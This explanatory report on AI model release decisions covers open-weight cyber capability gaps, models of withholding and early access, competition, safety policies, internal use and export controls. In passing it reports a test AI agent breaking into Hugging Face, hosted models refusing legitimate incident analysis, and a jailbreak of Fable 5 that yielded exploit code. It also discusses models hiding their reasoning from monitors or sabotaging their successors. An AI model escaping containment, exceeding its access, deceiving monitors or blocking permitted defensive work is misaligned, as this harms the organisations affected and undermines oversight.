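Inkling's developer could point to a stronger model that anyone could download, but the developer of the strongest open-weight model has to compare it with closed models. Defenders can also use the time open-weight models take to catch up to estimate how long they have before a new closed model's abilities become available without its safeguards.

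In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. For both figures, it matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

One set of tests contained 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically trained novice could do to those that need over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which gives the four-month figure. The other tests were cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before it.

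AISI considered the ranges weaker evidence because it had few of them. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the 32 steps of The Last Ones are not equal units of work, since later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The July estimate covered only cybersecurity and two open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

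Later figures suggest that they have begun to. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new cyber ranges with stronger security, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June.

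Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly as long as before, but their abilities have become much more dangerous. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, and that each successful attack cost about $42. Closed models had also advanced. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest range, while OpenAI's Astra models had already solved Zero Energy in the institute's tests.

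Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive checks for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier. By that standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not need them, since Astra was well ahead. But the release added a great deal for anyone who couldn't get past the safeguards on Astra or Mythos, because they had no equally capable model to download before November.

### Whom a restriction delays

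The gap between models doesn't show how long a particular group has to wait for a substitute. A state agency might steal a model, imitate it or buy access through a reseller, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software has few such options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically, with sophisticated adversaries who look for substitutes, opportunists who misuse whatever is easy to get, and defenders who are spread across many organisations.

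Commey assumes that, while a developer withholds its model, each group has a constant chance of obtaining a substitute in any short period. If a group's rate is r per year, the chance that it has a substitute after t years is 1 − exp(−r × t). Releasing the weights immediately raises that chance to 1, so the release adds exp(−r × t), the chance that the group would still have had no substitute.

For the baseline, Commey sets the rate at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunists have a rate close to zero because they hardly look for substitutes. The table shows how much of the capability a release adds for each group at different times, assuming the model is equally useful to all of them.

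| Time since release | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| One year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| Three years | 0.06 | 0.12 | Nearly 1 |

After a year, withholding the model would have held back defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because more of those adversaries would have found a substitute. It would have held back opportunists most of all, so the case for withholding depends largely on how much harm they could do.

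Commey assumed these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them. Other plausible rates reverse the result. If adversaries' rate were 0.2 and defenders' 1.5, a release would add 0.82 for adversaries after a year and 0.22 for defenders. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. AISI's figures can't supply the missing rates, because they give the time between two models' releases, not the time a particular criminal group or hospital needs to get a working substitute.

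The assumption that the groups find substitutes independently is also doubtful. If the most likely substitute is another developer's open-weight model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, and the outcome depends on who can put it to use. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, which a state can afford but a small hospital can't. Commey also tried adding delays between release and effective use. Releasing the weights to both groups on the same day then beat giving defenders a head start only when defenders could put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

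Restrictions can hold back defenders, as one incident shows. In July 2026 an autonomous agent from OpenAI's internal tests broke into parts of the sharing platform Hugging Face. The platform's security team tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished analysing more than 17,000 recorded events by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This was a single case, and nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the work. A vetted-access programme might have solved the problem without open weights, although the team would then have had to send sensitive records to another company.

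Commey then compared four policies, which were hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. He scored each on its benefits, misuse and defensive value, and applied a penalty to the open releases because nobody can recall the copies. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards scored highest in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access only in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

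These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Hosting alone won 32.3% of the time with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. The more useful result is that hosting alone won in only 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% where it was in the highest quarter. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore spend at least as much effort estimating what casual attackers would do with it as estimating how soon a rival state could get something similar.

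### A head start for defenders

Early access is meant to let defenders prepare while most attackers lack access. It works only if defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's formula calculates the chance of this from the rate at which defenders put protections in place, the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and the release date.

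Let m be the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying protections, s the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish in a tiny interval du around time u is m × exp(−m × u) × du. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is exp(−s × u). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to t gives

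m/(m+s) × (1 − exp(−(m+s) × t))

This is Commey's Proposition 5. The fraction m/(m+s) is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one group finishes before the public release.

In the table, s stays at 0.95 and the other two numbers vary. At rates of 4, 2.5 and 0.5, defenders take an average of three months, about five months and two years, respectively. Commey uses 2.5 as the baseline, and 4 is the top of the main range he tested.

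| Length of window | m = 4 | m = 2.5 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 14% | 9% | 2% |
| Three months | 57% | 42% | 10% |
| Six months | 74% | 60% | 18% |
| One year | 80% | 70% | 26% |
| No end date | 81% | 72% | 34% |

A two-week delay, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, gives even fast defenders only a 14% chance of finishing in time. The real figure may be lower, because the formula allows some defenders to finish on the first day, but fixing and testing software usually takes some minimum time. For slow defenders, a longer delay soon stops helping much, and the money would be better spent on speeding up their work.

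A developer that never publishes its weights doesn't fully control how long the window lasts either, since another company's open-weight model can end it. If that happened after 4 to 7 months, as AISI's July estimate suggests, the baseline defenders' chance would be roughly 50% to 63%. These figures are slightly low, because Commey's rate for adversaries already includes some possibility of a rival release.

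The formula describes one typical defender, so it doesn't show how much of society the selected group protects. It also leaves out leaks from that group and patches that don't work. Thinking Machines Lab says that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that each time access widens, more people who could misuse the models get it too.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026 is the closest real case to Commey's window. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. That month, Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on The Last Ones. Unlike in Commey's version, Anthropic kept the model on its own servers,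 so the end of the window depended on other developers.

Substitutes took between a few weeks and seven months to appear, depending on what counts as one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another hosted model, made a similarly large jump in cyber ability that spring. It may have helped attackers who could get past its safeguards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and those of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

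Thousands of discovered flaws show that the model was useful to the people who had it, but each flaw stays open to attack until somebody writes a patch, checks that it works and sends it out, and the people running the software install it. The best measure of Glasswing's success would be the share of those flaws that people had fixed by July or November on the machines in use. Commey lists the time between getting a model and having working protection among the quantities that nobody has yet measured.

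The US government has tried to speed up this stage. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. In the announcement, the White House said Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports, but it gave no figures for how long fixes took.

Who gets early access matters as well as how quickly flaws are fixed. A large software company in a restricted programme can protect millions of customers with one update, while a small project outside it may not learn of a flaw until an attacker uses it. A developer planning a period of restricted access could therefore choose recipients by how much vulnerable software they maintain, pay for help where maintainers are short of staff, and widen access once enough patches are installed, rather than on a fixed date. It would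 still need a plan in case a rival publishes comparable weights before the patches are ready.

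## Commercial and competitive effects of releasing, delaying or withholding

A period of restricted access like Project Glasswing may help defenders, but the developer loses sales. A release decision also changes the developer's position against its rivals, which can improve even when revenue falls. For example, a company that keeps a model for its own researchers earns no revenue from it but may build the next model sooner. The decision influences rivals too, who may hurry to match a release or feel able to wait if a competitor waits. It also affects how much power a few firms hold, because people who can't use the best models come to depend on those who can.

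A developer that counts only its own losses will tend to overstate the harm a delay does to society. Suppose a delay costs a company $200 million in sales, and customers spend $150 million of that on a competitor's similar model. The company loses the full $200 million, but most of its customers still have a model that suits them.

### The developer's payoff

A simple formula shows how a developer's interests can differ from society's:

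developer's payoff = profit − c × harm

Harm here means expected harm, the chance of damage multiplied by its size, and c is the share the developer bears. If a release would earn $300 million and cause $1 billion of expected harm, a developer that bears 10% of the harm gains $200 million, while other people bear the remaining $900 million. Releasing stays profitable until c reaches 30%, the $300 million in earnings divided by the $1 billion of harm.

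The formula leaves out benefits that the developer can't collect, such as the time a hospital saves with a free model. If those were worth $900 million in the example, society would gain $200 million overall from the release. A low c therefore doesn't prove that developers release too much, but it does mean that a release can be profitable without being worthwhile for society, especially when the possible harm is very large.

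Liability is the most direct way to raise c, the share of the harm that the developer bears. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Neither thinks liability is enough without regulation. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer with $100 billion would bear at most 5% of a $2 trillion catastrophe, so c is lowest for the greatest harms. Victims would also have to show which model was involved. A host's records might show this, but nobody keeps such records for downloaded weights, and someone else may have modified the model.

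Reputation raises c only if customers, recruits or investors notice the harm and blame the right company. Regulation can add fines or block a release. If it applies to every developer, it also changes the profit side of the formula, because a company loses much less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too.

### Why firms give weights away, and why some stop

Publishing a model's weights makes more commercial sense for a developer that doesn't rely on selling access to it, because any cloud company can host the published model and undercut the developer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Nvidia publishes models and sells the processors that run them. Thinking Machines Lab, which released Inkling, sells a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, so a popular open-weight model can bring it customers.

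Releasing weights for free also brings users to a developer that few people know or trust. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that users praised Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for everyday coding. Companies that build products around a model have some reason to stay with its developer, and outside engineers find its faults and write tools for it without pay.

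The developer can still earn something from hosting. Moonshot AI hosted both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing their weights, and until then it was the only legitimate source. Even afterwards, few customers had the hardware to run K3 themselves, so most had to rent it from Moonshot or another host. Licence terms that require large hosting firms to pay can protect part of this income.

Cheap open-weight models also push down rivals' prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, solved some of the same security tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 at a small fraction of the price. Anthropic sells models, so it has a lot to lose from such competition. A company that mainly sells advertising or processors loses little when models become cheap, and may gain.

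Shen described open weights as part of an innovation strategy that has been crucial to China's technological race with the United States. A government that wants domestic models used around the world has reason to support the companies that publish them. This makes publication more attractive than sales alone would.

The same motives can lead a developer to withhold its weights once it catches up. A company that trails its rivals gains users by publishing weights and gives away little that those rivals don't already have, whereas a leader would be giving them its advantage. This would explain why OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but kept its strongest models on its own servers.

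Safety concerns give companies another reason to stop open-sourcing their models, and this reason can be hard to distinguish from the commercial one. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as its models approached superintelligence. Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with the leading developers at the time, so it would have had a commercial reason to keep a successful model closed.

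Governments may also change their minds. In July 2026, Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen that China might come to find models with Mythos-like abilities too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Moonshot published two stronger models in the following months, so at least until November, the cyber risk had not outweighed the strategic and commercial reasons for publishing.

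### When rivals face the same choice

Competition can lead developers to release early even when all of them would prefer that everyone wait. Suppose two companies have similar models, and each can release now or spend six weeks improving its safeguards. Each earns $100 million if they release at the same time. If only one releases now, it earns $140 million and the other earns $60 million. Each early release causes $100 million of expected harm, and the company that released the model bears 20% of it. The table gives their payoffs in millions of dollars.

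| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 120 |
| **A releases now** | A 120, B 60 | A 80, B 80 |

A and B each gain $20 million by releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release and earn $80 million each, although they would each have earned $100 million if both had waited. Other people bear $160 million of the harm.

Waiting would become the better choice for each company if c rose above 40%, if a rule made both wait, or if waiting brought its own reward, worth more than $20 million in this example. Anthropic's strategy, which it calls the "Race to the Top", depends on rewards of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the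 practice.

That is one executive's account of his own company, and Mowshowitz points out that applicants who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. His larger objection is that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages others to go faster too. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

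### "If we do not release, someone else will"

People use the argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway to make two separate claims. The first is that the rival will get the customers, which is often true but concerns only the developer's profit. The second is that withholding the model will not prevent any harm, which needs much more support.

Timing matters even if a rival is very likely to release a similar model. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of doing so within a year, at a random point. Withholding the model would then keep such a model out of reach for an average of 60% of the year, because the delay lasts the full year in the 20% of cases where no rival releases one and averages half a year in the rest. Commey's comparison of release policies showed that the value of this time depends on who uses it.

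The argument that "someone else will" release a similar model also requires the rival's model to be available to the same people on similar terms. In the case of Claude Mythos Preview, similar hosted models appeared within weeks, but similar open-weight models took months.

The argument also treats the rival's decision as fixed, although the developer's release affects it. A successful release shows investors and competitors what is possible, gives competitors answers to imitate, and makes delay more expensive for them. In the two-company example, A is right that B will release anyway, but B is doing so partly because it expects A to release. If every developer reasons this way, the prediction comes true because they all act on it.

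The reasoning is much sounder when the substitute already exists and is available to the same people, as with the model that students published while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. A developer that relies on a substitute it only expects should be able to say which rival will release it, how soon, and with what safeguards.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Leading developers have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the other developer's.

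The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company's own adoption of them "may depend on whether" other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious measures for the industry. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry measures, but promises to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

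Anthropic dropped its unconditional approach to pausing development in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that promised pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it was not ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The revised policy argues that if only careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research.

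Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and that it replaced barriers to release with arguments that the company itself would find reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of his original goals was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards by making further progress depend on them. He now prefers ambitious public goals to specific commitments.

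The defence is reasonable if a rival's release has already raised the risk and a pause would not lower it. But Anthropic states in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up a firm promise because of a forecast. A policy of relaxing safeguards when a rival does also gives the rival less to lose by going first, since it can expect the others to follow. An offer to hold back if others do is better because it rewards them for waiting. It works only if each company can check what the others are doing, and much of that information is now private.

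Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that under the weaker commitment it can still pause development even when its policy does not require it to. In November, it voluntarily paused development.

### Two companies that delayed

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, twice in the summer of 2025. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not be ready that month because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. On 11 July, the week before the next planned launch, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

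OpenAI gave no estimate of what the delay cost. It probably lost little direct revenue, because it planned to give the model away, but other open-weight developers had more time to win users. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid an unfavourable comparison with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that Moonshot published on the day of the July postponement. No public evidence supports that motive, and OpenAI did carry out serious tests, in which it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. Altman did not attribute the June postponement to safety.

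Some news reports treated separate delays at Anthropic as one. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches, but he did not say in the statement by how long.

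The six-week delay applied to a model that Anthropic had not yet trained. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions and values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

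He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic published no figure for lost revenue, but the pause is also affecting its staffing. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

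Investors did not treat the news as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors may value caution, or they may have expected the delay to cost little. The rise may also be unrelated to the delay, since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing this pretraining run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The estimate comes from a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, and it measures only speed, so it leaves out any benefit from better-protected weights.

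Anthropic also faced some public pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. The delay gave Anthropic a convenient answer to such critics. The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as publicity, because they take people away from improving the next model. If the safeguards are not ready in January, Anthropic's decision on whether to extend the delay will be better evidence of its motives than the original announcement.

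### Keeping a model for internal use

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it for its own research. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, while others would stop training new ones.

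Mills's sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and some employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models caused during internal testing, supports that point.

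Withholding a model can also increase its developer's power. Mills reports that one option is to let outsiders use the strongest models only through finished products in fields such as science or business. The developer would then decide which industries benefit and could compete in them with better tools than anyone else has. It would also learn what AI can do sooner than governments and the public.

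In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it should not trust the model to build its successor. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Patel would also require that the public has been using the model for at least 90 days. He would still let companies take time to build safeguards before release, and would accept a public version that refuses to do frontier AI research.

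His central premise is that making a model safe for the public requires solving only some of the problems a company must solve before the model builds its successor. For example, a monitor that misses a user's attempt to make a biological weapon would probably also miss a model corrupting its successor's training data. The premise has some merit, because both kinds of monitoring may depend on reading the model's reasoning, which models can increasingly hide.

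But public release and internal use differ in who is trying to cause harm. A public model has to withstand strangers who keep rewording dangerous requests. Inside the company, a few known employees use the model, and the company can record everything and check the work slowly. A model with no harmful aims of its own but weak defences against jailbreaks could therefore be too risky to release and still reasonably safe for internal research. Another model might behave well for millions of customers but sabotage its successor when it gets the chance, which ordinary public use would never reveal. AdamYedidia (2026) finds the proposal convincing overall in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, but also doubts that a trouble-free public period would show a model was safe for internal research.

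Patel is more convincing when he says that companies will have less and less reason to release their best models. Release requires classifiers, legal work and extra training, which take effort away from research. It may also provoke the public or the government if new models replace workers. AdamYedidia quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. More than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

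These are an investor's estimates. They show that internal use is growing, but not that Anthropic could do without customers, whose payments help fund the research. There is also some evidence that Anthropic's internal models are more capable than its public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used a chart from METR's review of Anthropic to compare the two groups between late February and late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index.

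Patel's rule could backfire if companies had to release a model in order to use it for research. A company in a close race would have a strong reason to declare its safeguards ready too soon. Earlier release would also give rivals more of the model's answers to train their own models on, even if the public model refused to do AI research for them. Applying the rule to every developer, as Patel proposes, would reduce the competitive loss but not the temptation to release early.

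A better test for internal use is a separate assessment of what the model might do with the access researchers give it. Anthropic has limited one model's internal deployment while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It is also trying a 14-day wait before using models that advance the frontier to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months.

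Unlike Patel's rule, such waits would not reveal to the public what the company has built. Outside evaluators could partly make up for this by warning people about a dangerous model that the company has not released, provided that they are free to publish what they find. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

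## Licences and export controls: what the developer may permit and what the law allows

Even when a release would suit a developer's business, the developer has to decide what people may do with the model, and the government may restrict who can use it. The developer of an open-weight model sets its terms in a licence but has little power to enforce them once people have downloaded the weights. Governments can restrict access through export controls, which the United States applied to two hosted models in June 2026. Both models were offline for everyone within hours.

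### What a licence can do

A model licence gives people permission to copy, run and change the weights. It can set conditions, such as a ban on certain uses or a fee for large companies, and end the permission of anyone who breaks them. The developer can then ask a platform to remove a copy, or sue. But the model runs just as well for someone who ignores the licence. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and win in a court with jurisdiction over them.

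Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, because copyright protects human authorship and training produces weights automatically. If copyright doesn't cover them, a licence may still work as a contract with people who accepted it, but it would be harder to enforce against somebody who got a copy from a third party.

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and added a short usage policy. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4, with a separate list of forbidden uses. Moonshot AI wrote a licence specifically for Kimi-K3 and posted it on the model's Hugging Face page.

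| | Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Llama 4 licence | Kimi K3 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None in the licence; OpenAI's usage policy tells users to obey the law | Bans many uses, including weapons, malware and military work, and bans removing safety measures | Users must obey the law |
| Size thresholds | None | A company with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs Meta's permission | A product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3" |
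| Resale as a hosted service | Allowed | Allowed below the user threshold, with "Built with Llama" on display | A hosting company with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months needs a separate agreement |
| Termination | Copyright permission is irrevocable; patent permission ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent | Meta can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model | No termination clause |

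The Kimi K3 licence protects Moonshot's income in much more detail than it restricts misuse. Its resale rule covers companies that let outsiders send their own prompts or training data to a model. The rule's $20 million threshold counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, not only what they earn from Kimi. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the Kimi K2 licence a year earlier had added only the rule about displaying the name. On the day Moonshot published the K3 weights, seven providers were already selling access through the OpenRouter marketplace, most at Moonshot's own prices. The licence may have helped to keep those prices up, though a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is also expensive to run.

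A reseller can add its own terms. Databricks, which offers Kimi models on its data platform, forbids customers from using them or their output to build a competing model. Moonshot's public licence has no such ban, so someone who downloads the weights has more freedom than a Databricks customer.

Moonshot could probably act against a company that broke the resale rule even without a termination clause, because its licence grants permission only "subject to" its conditions. Moonshot would also find such a breach fairly easily, since cloud companies advertise the models they sell, and those companies have assets to lose.

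Meta's ban on military work is much harder to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but the researchers already had the weights. A ban like this can still deter law-abiding companies from such work, but it adds very little against criminals, who are breaking the law anyway.

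### What US export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. They cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending any of these abroad is an export, and some exports need a licence from BIS.

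An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California shows a controlled design to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign. An AI company could therefore need a licence before letting some of its own researchers handle controlled weights.

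Published material is generally exempt from export controls. Software and information count as published once the public can get them and is free to pass them on. The exemption protects free access to information and fits open weights well, although a US developer might lose it if its licence forbade people to share the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exemption for Fable 5 too, as widely disseminated software. That argument seems weaker than the one for open weights, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not get a copy of it.

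BIS usually sets controls by publishing a rule. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before announcing a wider restriction.

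US export controls first covered model weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies could not export these weights to countries in the most restricted tier. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in the most trusted tier could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

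The rule exempted open-weight models. A developer would have had to meet strict conditions to keep a powerful model's weights in a guarded data centre overseas, but could have published the same weights for anyone to download. The exemption reflected the fact that nobody can keep a published file out of a particular country, but it meant that the heaviest duties applied to the models that developers already controlled best.

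In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". It has not enforced the rule since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By June 2026 the government had no working controls on closed weights, and it had never controlled the use of models over the internet.

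### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

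Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

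Checking the people who logged in would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies had built the models into their own software. A request could come from a program that served staff in several countries, with nothing to show which of them had prompted it.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release any new models. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting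 the company.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick's letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which is understandable because the government knew who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

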